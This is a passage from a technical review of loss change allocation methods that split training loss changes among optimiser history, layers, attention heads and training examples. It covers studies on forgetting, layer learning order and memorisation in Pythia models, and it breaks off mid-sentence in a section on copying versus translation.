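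The parts add up because of the path integral, even if the comparison of gradients isn't formally a kernel. The constant $b$ causes some trouble for predictions because an untrained network already gives different outputs for different inputs. Bell and colleagues avoided this by setting the last layer's initial weights to zero. Loss change allocation doesn't have this problem because it splits only the change in loss.

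### Checks and limits

*ExPLAIND* also reproduced every classification by two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for cats and dogs. It used 100 integration points per step, the number needed for the modular-addition transformer. For all three networks, the output probabilities were almost identical to the originals.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the scores identify weights that the finished network needs. They gave each weight in the digit classifier an importance score, then set the lowest-scoring 70% to 99% of the weights to zero, except in the output layer, and did not retrain the network. Accuracy was about as good as with a standard method that removes small weights and retrains after each round, and the outputs stayed closer to the original network's at every pruning level. This supports the scores as measures of importance, but it does not show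 whether their signs are right or whether the division between momentum and the current gradient is meaningful.

The scores for training examples did less well. The researchers retrained the digit classifier on random subsets of its data and used the original run's scores to predict the retrained models' outputs. The predictions were about as good as those of TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of training and test examples at several points in training. TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, did slightly better, except when the subsets left out only 0.1% of the data. For the cat and dog classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.06 for *ExPLAIND* and 0.05 for the other two, so none of the three methods predicted the outputs well.

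Exact scores can fail this test because they describe one training run. Without a given example, the parameters would have taken a different path and every later gradient would have changed, but the formula keeps the path fixed. *ExPLAIND* therefore warns against reading its scores as causal explanations. The same warning applies to momentum and weight decay, so the share allocated to momentum does not measure how much the loss would have differed without it.

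The split is also coarser with saved checkpoints alone, because a checkpoint stores Adam's first moment as a single total. An analyst can measure the effect of optimiser history but can't divide it among the training examples that produced it. In the simulated updates of EuroLLM-1.7B, the contribution of this total kept changing sign from one checkpoint to the next. *ExPLAIND* interprets this as evidence that momentum contributes to the short-term oscillation of the loss. However, the checkpoints are too far apart in training to show how quickly the sign changes.

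### Optimiser history and forgetting

Ruscio and colleagues used the split between history and current gradient to study forgetting. They trained three small language models (Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B-Base) to label the sentiment of a text and then the topic of a news story, using a single token for each label. The first task lasted 600 updates and the second 128, and Adam kept its running averages when the task changed. The new task reused the old answer tokens in half of the 18 runs and used different ones in the other half. They used no weight decay, so each update consisted of history, the current gradient and a small rounding error.

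Ruscio and colleagues used the loss on the old task as the evaluation loss and divided it into leakage and confusion. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3, the other old answer has 0.1, and the rest of the vocabulary has 0.6. The loss is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ nats. Leakage accounts for $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ nats and measures how much probability is on tokens outside the old answers. Confusion accounts for the other $-\ln 0.75 = 0.29$ nats and measures how much of the probability on the old answers is on the wrong one.

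Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. The models became less likely to give the old answers, even though most got better at distinguishing between them. The three Pythia models whose new task had different answer tokens ended with zero accuracy on the old task. When restricted to the two old answers, they were still correct 63%, 78% and 81% of the time.

The researchers then replayed 13 of the runs and computed a first-order estimate for every update on 32 test texts. In all 13, history's contributions added up to an increase in leakage and the current gradient's to a decrease. In one Pythia run with different answer tokens, leakage rose by 4.54 nats, which means the typical probability of giving an old answer fell by a factor of about 94. History contributed +4.59 nats and the current gradient −0.68. The remaining +0.62 came almost entirely from curvature.

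History contains gradients of different ages, and their contributions had different signs. The table breaks down the same Pythia run by gradient age. Each weight in the table is an age group's share of Adam's first moment once training has run for a while.

| Age of gradient | Weight in the first moment | Contribution to leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% | −0.68 |
| 1–4 updates | 31% | −0.65 |
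| 5–16 updates | 42% | +3.38 |
| 17 or more updates | 17% | +1.84 |
| Left over from the old task | close to 0 | +0.02 |

Gradients from the last four updates lowered leakage in 12 of the 13 replays, while gradients from both older groups raised it in all 13. Almost all of the damage came from gradients of the new task, which accumulated after the task changed, so clearing Adam's memory at the change would have done little.

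The effect of history also varied from update to update, mainly because the direction of history changed. Changes in the angle between history and the old-task gradient accounted for 77% to 84% of the variation, and changes in the lengths of the two vectors accounted for the rest. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 replays, the old-task gradient kept nearly the same direction between consecutive updates (a typical cosine of 0.998 or more), while the direction of history changed noticeably (about 0.90).

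Forgetting can also happen without momentum. Ruscio and colleagues trained Pythia in three separate runs at the same learning rate, using Adam without its first moment, and old-task loss still rose by 0.9 to 1.5 nats. The current gradient was the only source of movement in those runs, so it doesn't always protect against forgetting. In the runs with momentum, it may have lowered leakage by correcting movements that momentum had carried too far.

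Momentum makes the damage more persistent. The researchers used the first-order estimate for each update to predict whether the next one would raise the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats. For Pythia with ordinary Adam, this ranked a harmful update above a harmless one 92% of the time. Without the first moment, the figure was 43%, slightly worse than guessing.

### Resetting the momentum

To test whether momentum affects forgetting, Ruscio and colleagues set the first moment to zero just before an update but kept the parameters, the minibatch and the average of squared gradients. The update then followed the current gradient alone. This would normally make it much smaller, so they rescaled the update to each block of parameters to the size it would have had with momentum. Any difference in the loss then came from the direction of the update. The table gives the immediate changes in test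 loss for three SmolLM2 updates, all at step 8 of the new task.

| Optimiser and run | Old task, history kept | Old task, history erased | New task, history kept | New task, history erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, seed 23 | +0.100 | −0.275 | −0.218 | −0.412 |
| Adam, seed 21 | +0.080 | −0.036 | +0.040 | −0.911 |
| Adam, seed 22 | −0.038 | −0.012 | −0.271 | −0.050 |

Erasing the stored gradients helped both tasks in the first two cases and hurt both in the third. These gradients clearly affect forgetting, but whether they help depends on the point in training.

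A longer experiment erased history at update 8, 32 or 64 and then trained for 32 more. Averaged over the three starting points, the old-task loss ended lower in all six Adam runs, by 0.127 nats on average for Pythia and 0.267 for SmolLM2. In Pythia, leakage fell by 0.227 nats and confusion rose by 0.100. The model gave the right old answer 6.3 percentage points more often, but its ability to choose between the old answers hardly changed.

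Some of this benefit may only reflect slower learning of the new task. The advantage nearly disappeared among Pythia models that had reached the same loss on the new task. Erasing history left the old-task loss 0.004 nats higher at one target loss and 0.026 nats lower at the other. The rescaling applied only to the first update, so later steps could also differ in size.

### When the first-order estimate is enough

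The results by source and by age rest on first-order estimates, which Ruscio and colleagues checked by integrating along a sample of the updates. Of 96 randomly sampled Pythia and SmolLM2 updates, 87 passed the numerical checks, and 19 of those raised the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats. In 17 of the 19, the slope at the start of the update accounted for most of the increase, and curvature added less than a quarter. In the other two, curvature added 30% and 50%. All seven large increases checked in Qwen also followed the starting slope.

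The estimate occasionally gets the sign wrong. In another experiment, eight models learned to associate numbered objects with colours. Four of the 421 large increases in old-task loss came from updates for which the starting slope predicted a fall. One was the update mentioned earlier, which raised the old-task loss by 0.29 nats. Based on the starting slope, history would have lowered the loss by 0.09 nats. Over the whole step, history raised it by 0.31 nats, while the current gradient lowered it by 0.02.

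These counts may understate the problem. More than a third of the Pythia paths, including those selected for large increases, failed at least one numerical check, and strongly curved paths are probably harder to integrate.

As in the image classifiers, the first-order errors added up over whole runs. In all 13 replays, leakage rose by more than the first-order total. In one Qwen run, history contributed +2.33 nats and the current gradient −2.20, for a predicted rise of 0.13 nats, but leakage actually rose by 1.25 nats.

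The missing amount probably does not overturn the main result. Even if all of it belonged to the current gradient, the current gradient's total would still be negative in 12 of the 13 replays, and history's total would still be positive in all 13. The pattern could reverse in more replays only if curvature shifted large amounts between the two sources without changing their sum. Integrating every update would rule this out, but Ruscio and colleagues integrated only a sample.

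### Does stale information make layers hurt?

Lan and colleagues suggested that some layers raise the loss because their updates use out-of-date information. In ResNet-20, the last layer stopped raising the loss when they reduced its momentum. The forgetting experiments fit part of this idea, because older gradients raised a loss that more recent ones lowered within the same updates.

However, the two studies measured different losses. ResNet-20 was evaluated on its training loss, which a minibatch gradient step lowers on average, to first order. A layer that keeps raising this loss therefore needs an explanation, and old gradients are one possibility. The forgetting experiments measured the loss on a task that the model was no longer training on. Even a current gradient from the new task can raise that loss, so the increase is not in itself evidence that old gradients are responsible.

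Ruscio and colleagues likewise note that their age groups show where the increase in leakage came from but do not isolate staleness as its cause. One could test for staleness by recomputing an old minibatch's gradient at the current parameters. If the stored gradient raised the old-task loss and the recomputed one lowered it, staleness would be the cause. If both raised it, the content of that minibatch would be a better explanation.

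A few of their measurements concern the task the model was learning at the time, which is closer to the ResNet-20 case. In the second row of the reset table, the ordinary Adam update raised the new task's test loss by 0.04 nats, while a step of the same size along the current gradient lowered it by 0.91. In one Qwen update from the colour experiment, history raised the new task's loss by 0.034 nats while the current gradient lowered it by 0.007. But in the third row of the table, keeping the history was better for the new task. These measurements cover single updates of whole networks, whereas the ResNet-20 result covers particular layers over 5,000 steps. Settling the question would require computing the same split between history and current gradient for each layer, using the training loss.

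## When different layers do their learning

Lan and colleagues found that the layers of a network tend to make their largest gains on exactly the same individual training steps. This is compatible with other researchers' finding that, over thousands of steps, some layers learn, or settle into their final form, much earlier than others.

### Peaks on the same step

Adding up a layer's allocations at each step gives a learning curve for that layer. Lan and colleagues looked for peaks in these curves, where a layer lowered the loss by more than it did on the steps just before and after, and kept the 20 largest for each layer. In the fully connected MNIST network, which has three layers and trained for 880 steps, 12 of the 20 peaks fell on the same step in all three layers.

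They then repeated the count for each digit separately. The training loss is an average over images, so the loss on images of sevens, for example, can serve as its own evaluation loss. On average, 9.4 of a digit's 20 peaks lined up across all three layers.

Some peaks would line up by chance, especially early in training, where most of the learning takes place and large peaks crowd together. To measure this, Lan and colleagues moved each layer's peaks by a random amount of up to two steps in either direction, which keeps the peaks in the same part of training but breaks their exact alignment. The average fell from 9.4 to 0.4 (p < 0.001). Most of the remaining 0.4 comes from the real alignment, because with five possible shifts, all three layers get the same shift 1 time in 25, and 9.4/25 is about 0.38.

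Lan and colleagues examined the first 400 steps of training ResNet-20. For each class of image, an average of 5.8 steps had peaks in at least half of the layers, and another 16.6 had peaks in a quarter to a half of them. If each of the 22 layers had its 20 peaks at random steps, fewer than one of the 400 steps, on average, would have peaks in six or more layers. Real peaks cluster, so the number expected by chance is probably somewhat higher.

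An allocation is a parameter's movement multiplied by its gradient, and Lan and colleagues concluded that the shared peaks come from both. Movement alone can't explain the results for single digits, because an update moves the parameters in the same way whichever digit's loss is measured. Gradients alone don't seem to explain them either, because the peaks in each layer's gradients formed a clearly different pattern from the peaks in the allocations. However, the evidence about gradients is a comparison of plots rather than a statistical test.

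The minibatch may be the common cause, since every layer's update comes from the same sample of images. The MNIST network took 220 steps to go through its training data, which implies about 250 images per minibatch. Each minibatch would then contain an average of 25 sevens, typically varying by about five. A minibatch with many clear sevens would push all three layers towards recognising sevens, and the slopes at that moment would determine how much the loss on sevens fell. Lan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could by training on minibatches with equal numbers of each digit and counting the aligned peaks again.

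### How shared peaks fit different schedules

A peak only has to be larger than its two neighbours, so layers can share peaks and still learn at different times. Suppose early in training the loss falls by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01 on three consecutive steps, with 90% of each fall allocated to a lower layer and 10% to an upper one. Both layers peak on the second step, with allocations of −0.027 and −0.003. If the shares reverse late in training, the two layers will still peak together, but the lower layer will have learned mostly early and the upper layer mostly late.

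Keeping only the 20 largest peaks limits how different the schedules can be when the peaks align. In this example, the lower layer's largest peaks would all come early and the upper layer's would all come late, so the two lists would have no steps in common. The close alignment in the MNIST network therefore suggests that its three layers also had similar schedules. The ResNet-20 count is weak evidence about schedules because it leaves out the last 4,600 steps.

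Lan and colleagues suggested that transformers might behave differently, but the two studies that have since allocated loss to transformer layers can't show whether they do. Zhu and colleagues averaged their allocations over 15 updates, which blurs single-step peaks, and *ExPLAIND* simulated isolated updates thousands of steps apart.

### Layers in translation transformers

A translation transformer has two stacks of layers: an encoder, which processes the original sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Zhu and colleagues trained such models on two standard datasets, one for German to English and one for English to German. In the decoder, each layer lowered the loss more over the whole run than the layer below it. In the encoder, the first and last layers contributed more than those between them. The patterns were similar for training and test loss.

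The paper's introduction says that the encoder's last layer contributed most, but its conclusion says that the first layer did. The detailed results support only the weaker claim that the layers at both ends contributed more than those in the middle.

Zhu and colleagues divided each group's allocation by its number of parameters, so their values are averages per parameter. This hardly affects comparisons within the encoder or within the decoder, where all layers are the same size, but it matters much more for their finding that the embeddings contributed very little. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, an embedding matrix has about 19 million parameters, roughly six times as many as an encoder layer in the usual base model. The matrix would therefore have lowered the loss about as much as the layer if its average per parameter were a sixth of the layer's.

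Rare words also lower the embeddings' average. Zhu and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 25 groups by frequency and found that the most frequent words accounted for most of the embeddings' allocation. A word's input embedding receives a gradient only when the word appears in the minibatch, so most of the matrix has little effect on the loss at any one step.

In the German-to-English results, higher layers generally contributed more than lower ones throughout training. Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that higher layers keep developing after lower ones have converged. But contributing more throughout training shows that a layer learned more, not that it learned later. To compare when layers learn, one would have to divide each layer's allocation in each interval by that layer's total. The encoder's first layer must be an exception to the general pattern for at least part of training,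 because its total was larger than those of the middle layers above it.

### Two phases in EuroLLM

*ExPLAIND* grouped the loss change allocations from its 37 simulated updates to EuroLLM-1.7B by parameter type and depth. Until about step 60,000, most of the fall in loss came from the MLP layers. After that, attention layers also lowered the loss, and the intermediate layers and those near the input gained influence relative to those near the output. The embeddings contributed little.

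*ExPLAIND* is inconsistent about which MLP layers drove learning at first. According to the main text, it was the layers near the input, followed by those near the output, but according to a figure caption, the layers near the output were the main drivers from the start. Both versions describe a shift from MLP layers towards attention.

The effect of weight decay changed at around the same time, growing sharply until about step 50,000 and more slowly afterwards. In the output embeddings, weight decay lowered the loss before step 60,000 and raised it later. *ExPLAIND* suggests that the model first built representations, mainly in its MLP layers, and then learned to combine information from across the context. The allocations are consistent with this idea but can't confirm it, because they show where the loss fell and not what the model learned.

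*ExPLAIND* adds up the allocations in each group without dividing by the group's number of parameters. The early lead of the MLP layers may therefore partly reflect their size, since MLP blocks hold well over half of each layer's parameters in most models of this design. Size can't explain the later shift because it stays the same throughout training. A layer's relative influence can also grow only because the contributions of other layers shrink faster.

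The turning point came at roughly step 60,000. If the real training steps used batches as large as the simulated ones, that was after about 755 billion tokens, or 19% of the total. If the 37 checkpoints were evenly spaced, only about seven came before the turning point.

### Representations settle from the bottom up

An older line of research tracks a layer's outputs rather than the loss, to find when they start to match its outputs at the end of training. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) ran a fixed set of images through a network at many points in training and recorded each neuron's output for every image. To compare two versions of a layer, their method first discards the directions in which the outputs barely vary. It then finds the combinations of neurons in one version that correlate best with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means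 each version is a linear transformation of the other, apart from the discarded directions.

In two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input reached their final representations first, though the layers closest to the output did not follow this order. Raghu and colleagues used this finding to save computation by freezing layers one after another during training, starting from the input. These networks also did better on new images.

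Other researchers have found that earlier layers also settle sooner in language models. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) reports this order for recurrent networks. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, found it at every size of Pythia model they studied, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used another similarity score, centred kernel alignment, to compare what each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream during training with what it adds at the end. After 20% of training, the average score in the largest model was 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, reproduced Raghu and colleagues' layer-freezing results with a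 measure that compares sets of representative activations.

There are several explanations for this order. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* argues that lower layers have flatter minima, which make their gradients more stable and their training faster. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) points out that faster training in lower layers goes against the intuition that vanishing gradients slow them down. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) mentions the possibilities that deeper layers move further from their starting values and that the gradients of lower layers vanish as the loss becomes small. If the gradients vanish, a lower layer might stop before it has learned everything useful. A layer with zero slope has zero allocation whether or not it has finished learning, so allocation can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

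Part of the order comes from how the scores work. A layer's output depends on all the layers below it, so a change in the first layer usually changes every later representation, even if the later layers' own parameters stay fixed. Upper layers would therefore tend to settle later even if all the layers' parameters moved at the same pace. Allocation avoids this problem because it multiplies slopes by the movements of the layer's own parameters, so a frozen upper layer has an allocation of zero however much its output changes.

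### A settled layer can still change the loss

A layer can keep lowering the loss after its similarity score has stopped changing. Suppose a layer outputs $c$ for pictures of cats and $-c$ for pictures of dogs, and the network uses this number as the log-odds that the picture shows a cat. The loss is then

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-c})$$

If the layer's weights grow and $c$ rises from 1 to 3, the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.049 nats, and the layer receives the whole allocation of −0.265. Its early and final outputs are perfectly correlated, so the similarity score is 1 throughout. Centred kernel alignment is also unaffected by this kind of rescaling. The similarity measure in *SVCCA* does not change under a wider range of transformations, including any invertible linear transformation of the neurons.

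Later learning in other layers can also make a small movement more effective, as a larger $b$ did for the movement in $a$ in the two-parameter model. For example, a slight improvement to a lower-layer feature may matter more once the upper layers have learned to use it.

A layer can accumulate a large allocation without moving far if its parameters keep circling a position they have already reached. This may have happened in the first layer of ResNet-20, but Lan and colleagues did not measure whether the layer's representation had stopped changing.

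These effects could explain why the lower layers of EuroLLM gained influence after about 19% of training, when one might expect them to have finished learning. Most layers of the largest Pythia model already resembled their final state by a similar point, but EuroLLM's layers may approach their final state at a different pace. A direct test would compute the similarity scores and the allocations at the same EuroLLM checkpoints.

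### Output layers before attention

Two papers from 2026 examine the very beginning of training, where the order depends on the type of matrix more than on depth. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a transformer with one attention layer and a linear output layer. It had to decide whether a string contained a particular symbol, without being told which one. Its output is

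$$f = \sum_i \beta_i\gamma_i - 1$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. The shares add up to 1. If $\alpha_i$ is the attention parameter for symbol $i$, the slope of the output with respect to it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \gamma_i\Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j\Big)$$

When all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero, because moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the output. The loss then has no slope with respect to the attention parameters, so their allocation is zero to first order. They can start to reduce the loss only once the output weights differ. In an experiment with 50 symbols, attention barely moved for the first 30 steps and was close to its final state by step 127.

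Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that this model can learn the task with one step on the output layer, then one large step on attention, then further training of the output layer. If training instead starts from equal attention and takes a single attention step before training the output layer, it fails for at least one target symbol. The output layer also learned ahead of attention in their experiments on other tasks, though only briefly when the model had to check whether the number of switches between two letters was even. The three-stage procedure did less well when a string had to contain two particular symbols, reaching 93% accuracy, about the same as training attention alone. Training everything together reached 99%. The model for this task had four heads with random output weights, and some heads may have favoured a target symbol from the start.

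In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived a similar order for multi-layer attention-only transformers trained on natural text from very small initial weights. Let $\tau$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. At first, the output matrix grows in proportion to $\tau$, the value matrices in proportion to $\tau^2$, and the matrices that combine queries and keys in proportion to $\tau^4$. The formulas are the same for every layer, so all layers follow the same schedule at this stage.

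These growth rates imply even larger differences in how fast the allocations grow, although Im and colleagues did not compute allocations. With small steps of full-batch gradient descent, the allocation at each step is proportional to the squared slope. The slopes scale as 1, $\tau$ and $\tau^3$, so the cumulative allocations scale as $\tau$, $\tau^3$ and $\tau^7$. Doubling the training time would double the allocation to the output matrix but multiply the allocation to the query-key matrices by 128. Adam would probably make the difference smaller because its steps depend little on the size of the gradient.

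EuroLLM's shift from MLP layers to attention resembles this order, but the same mechanism probably doesn't explain it. The theorem covers only the first moments of training, and attention in Han and Ghoshdastidar's model caught up within about a hundred steps, compared with 60,000 in EuroLLM. The layer that learns first also doesn't necessarily contribute most, since an output matrix could lead for the first few hundred steps and still account for little of the total fall in loss, as it seems to have done in the translation models.

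Im and colleagues also compared their formulas with Pythia-1.4B. Early in training, the token associations in nearly all of its layers closely matched the predicted ones. The layers then moved away from this common pattern, starting with the earlier layers. The researchers also examined individual attention heads in layers 2, 13 and 24, and those in layer 13 diverged from one another fastest. A layer's allocation would not show such differences because it is the sum over its heads.

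## Assigning loss change to attention heads

A head's allocation is the sum of the allocations to its own weights. In the two-layer GPT-2 model described earlier, those weights are 96 rows of each of the query, key and value matrices and 96 columns of the output matrix. For head $h$ at step $t$,

$$A_{t,h} = \langle \delta W_Q^h, \bar G_Q^h\rangle + \langle \delta W_K^h, \bar G_K^h\rangle + \langle \delta W_V^h, \bar G_V^h\rangle + \langle \delta W_O^h, \bar G_O^h\rangle$$

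Here $\delta W$ is the movement of a slice during the step, $\bar G$ is its average gradient along the segment, and the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The first two terms give the effect of changes in where the head attends, and the last two give that of changes in what it copies from there. Many models also have query, key and value biases, which divide among the heads in the same way.

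Slicing the query, key and value weights by head is easy to get wrong because models store them in different orders. GPT-2 stores the queries of all heads together, then all the keys, then all the values, while the Pythia models store each head's query, key and value rows side by side. Using the GPT-2 layout on Pythia would mix weights from different heads. Comparing the sum over heads with the measured loss change would not reveal the mistake, because the sum is the same however the weights are grouped.

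### Parameters that several heads share

Some parameters are shared by several heads. The normalisation multipliers before an attention block rescale the input to every head in the layer, and the output bias is a single vector added to the sum of the heads' outputs. Embeddings affect every head in the network.

Many newer models also share keys and values between attention heads. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) has 16 query heads per layer but only eight sets of key and value matrices, so two query heads share each set. These shared matrices hold a third of the attention weights.

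The simplest solution is to treat the two query heads and their shared matrices as one unit. The chain rule also allows a finer split. If each query head is treated as having its own copy of the shared key matrix, and the copies always stay equal, the slope for the shared matrix is the sum of the slopes for the copies, so its allocation divides exactly between the heads. For example, if a shared weight moves by 0.1 and its average slope is −0.5 through one head and +0.3 through the other, the movement lowers the loss by 0.05 through the first head and raises it by 0.03 through the second, for a total allocation of −0.02. Both changes come from the same movement, so neither could have happened without the other.

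Copies would also work for normalisation multipliers and, in principle, for embeddings. But copying embeddings would make the result hard to interpret, because a head's total would then include changes in the meaning of individual words as well as changes to the head itself. Listing embeddings, normalisation, output biases and MLP blocks separately is clearer. The heads' allocations then add up to only part of the loss change.

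### A head can be essential and receive nothing

An allocation measures how changes to a head's weights during training affected the loss. Ablation measures how much a trained network depends on a head by removing that head's output. The two measures can give very different results for the same head.

Suppose two heads, A and B, add $u$ and $v$ to the log-odds of the right answer, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-(u+v)})$. Both $u$ and $v$ start at zero. Head A learns first, raising $u$ to 2, then stops changing. Head B then raises $v$ to 1.

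| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation while A learns | −0.566 | 0 |
| Allocation while B learns | 0 | −0.078 |
| Rise in the final loss if the head is removed | 0.265 | 0.078 |

Head A is allocated none of the loss change while head B learns, yet removing A from the trained model raises the loss more than three times as much as removing B. The allocations add up to the full 0.64 fall in loss. The two ablation results add up to only 0.34, because removing either head raises the loss less when the other is still present.

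Allocation also depends on the order in which heads learn. If B had learned first, its allocation would have been −0.380 and A's −0.265, although the finished model and its ablation results would be identical. A head whose weights stay at their random starting values has an allocation of zero, even if later layers have learned to use its output.

Conversely, an allocation could record how a head's learning lowered the loss even when ablation shows that the network can now do without that head. This could happen when heads duplicate one another, as the induction heads in Singh and colleagues' networks did.

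A head's behaviour can change while its own weights stay fixed, because its inputs come from earlier layers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows one head of Pythia-160M through the saved checkpoints. The share of the head's attention that went to the second mention in the test prompts rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. These measurements can't show whether the head's own weights changed or earlier layers began to supply more useful inputs. The head's allocation over the same 1,000 steps would include only the loss change from updates to its own weights.

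Ablation results depend on the chosen measure of performance, just as allocations depend on the evaluation loss. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs hold a compact summary of the task shown in the prompt. The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and removed selected heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples much more than removing induction heads did. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads was about as harmful as removing random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. But when performance was measured by the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done, removing induction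 heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters.

They also found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Ablating such a head after training would not show its earlier role. Its cumulative allocation would combine the gains from both roles, so an analyst would need to look at the allocation over time, preferably with a separate evaluation loss for each kind of task.

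### Memorised text in Pythia

The closest study to a head-by-head allocation is *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, in which Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined memorised text in six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Their sample had 32 memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data ("recited"), 32 that occurred at most five times ("recollected"), and 64 control sequences with similar numbers of repetitions that the models had not memorised.

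For each available checkpoint they simulated one update, with the sequences inserted into a batch of about two million tokens. They then split the loss change on each sequence with the *ExPLAIND* formula and wrote each source's contribution as

$$I = -\lVert \bar G\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos(\bar G, u)$$

where $\bar G$ is the average gradient of the sequence's loss along the update and $u$ is the amount that the source subtracts from the parameters. The first factor is the sensitivity of the loss to parameter changes, the second is the size of the update, and the third is the alignment between the two. Positive alignment lowers the loss. The same formula applies to a single head, where it separates three reasons for a zero allocation: small movements of the head's weights would not affect the loss, the weights did not move, or they moved in a direction that left the loss unchanged.

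In Pythia-1B, sensitivity and update size followed similar trends for memorised and control sequences, but alignment differed. A sequence's gradient is usually aligned with the update that the sequence itself produces. This alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. From step 256 onwards, updates from other text in the batch were negatively aligned with the recited sequences, so they tended to erase the model's memory of those sequences. For recollected and control sequences, this alignment stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited sequences need many repetitions because training on other text keeps damaging the memory, while recollected sequences survive with few repetitions.

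Both the learning and the forgetting were strongest in the lower layers. Memorised sequences were most sensitive to changes in these layers and most aligned with their own updates there. The damage that other text caused to recited sequences was concentrated in layers 0 to 3. Among matrix types, MLP layers contributed most to the alignment. This may be partly because Pythia's MLP blocks have twice as many weights as its attention blocks, and each group's contribution is a share of the whole model's alignment. But size can't explain why the MLP contribution was about twice as large for memorised sequences as for controls.

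These differences help predict which sequences a model will memorise. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only a sequence's loss was right for 84.4% of the 128 sequences. Adding alignment, sensitivity and update size raised this to 90.6%, a gain of eight sequences.

### The missing optimiser history

Public Pythia checkpoints do not include Adam's running averages, so Eichin and colleagues estimated the average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences and corrected for the extra noise of a small sample. They set the first moment to zero, so they left out optimiser history altogether.

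That is a large omission, because with Pythia's $\beta_1$ of 0.9, past gradients have most of the weight in Adam's first moment. The results therefore describe the effect of a fresh batch and of weight decay, not of a full training step. Past gradients could matter a great deal for the conclusions about forgetting, as they did in Ruscio and colleagues' experiments. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the omission could bias their results.

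### Removing memorised text

Eichin and colleagues tested whether the scores identified weights that the model uses. They added up each parameter's contributions to memorising the 64 sequences over all checkpoints up to a given step, then set the parameters with the most negative totals to zero in the finished model. With scores up to step 2,000, Pythia-1B could reproduce almost none of the sequences after 0.02% of its eligible parameters were set to zero. With scores from later in training, 0.002% was enough, or about 16,000 weights excluding embeddings. In these smaller interventions, the loss on control text changed by less than 0.1.

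The experiment chose the weights using the same 64 sequences it tested them on, so it doesn't show whether the model would also lose other memorised text. It also differs from the allocation because setting a weight to zero removes its entire value, including its initial value, whereas an allocation covers only how the weight changed during training.

The embeddings had some of the highest scores, so a ranking of all parameters selected mostly embeddings. Zeroing those weights damaged predictions on control text as fast as it removed memorised text. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the embedding scores are a by-product of training and do not show where the memories are, and they left embeddings out of the later experiments. The high scores were a misleading guide to what to remove, but they may still be correct as allocations. A change to a word's embedding can help the model predict a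 memorised sentence and many other sentences containing the same word, so zeroing the embedding would harm all of them.

Most of the selected weights outside the embeddings were in attention layers. Until about step 20,000, updates from one recited sequence also tended to help the others, mostly through attention in the lower layers. This suggested that the sequences relied on a shared mechanism, perhaps in a single head. The software stored the decomposition only for whole attention layers, so Eichin and colleagues could not look up each head's share. Instead, they set the weights to zero one head at a time in the three attention layers with the highest alignment.

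Zeroing most heads made little difference. But with head 0 in layer 0 zeroed, the model could still reproduce only five recited sequences and one recollected sequence out of 64. Even without any intervention, it failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the sampled sequences exactly. Zeroing this head also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25 nats, so the head also affects predictions on other text.

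In models with up to 1 billion parameters, zeroing one head removed most memorised text. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. The number of heads can't explain this, since Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 384 heads. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the mechanism over several heads. A single important head could also lie outside the three layers they searched, although the layers with the highest alignment were further up in the larger models.

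An attention head is a coarse unit for this kind of intervention. In Pythia-1B, a head has about 2.1 million weights, roughly 130 times as many as the smallest effective selection of individual weights, and removing it damaged ordinary predictions more than removing the selected weights did.

### Copying and translation

Körner and colleagues used the same decomposition to study how a model learns to translate. They trained their model on 37 billion tokens in nine languages, without deliberately including translated text, and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. The test had 7,200 word pairs, and each prompt gave five translated examples before the word to translate.

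Early in training, the model often copied the source word or one of the example answers instead of translating. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations, and wrong copies became less common. By the end it translated 32.1% of the words correctly.

To find the parameters behind this change, Körner and colleagues computed two losses for each difficult word, one with the correct translation as the target and one with the copied source word. At each checkpoint, they added parallel sentences (the same meaning in several languages) to the training batch and simulated an update. A parameter group's score is its effect on the copying loss minus its effect on the translation loss. If a group's update lowered the copying loss by 0.03 and the translation loss by 0.01, its score is −0.02 and the group promotes copying, even though it also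 made the translation more likely.

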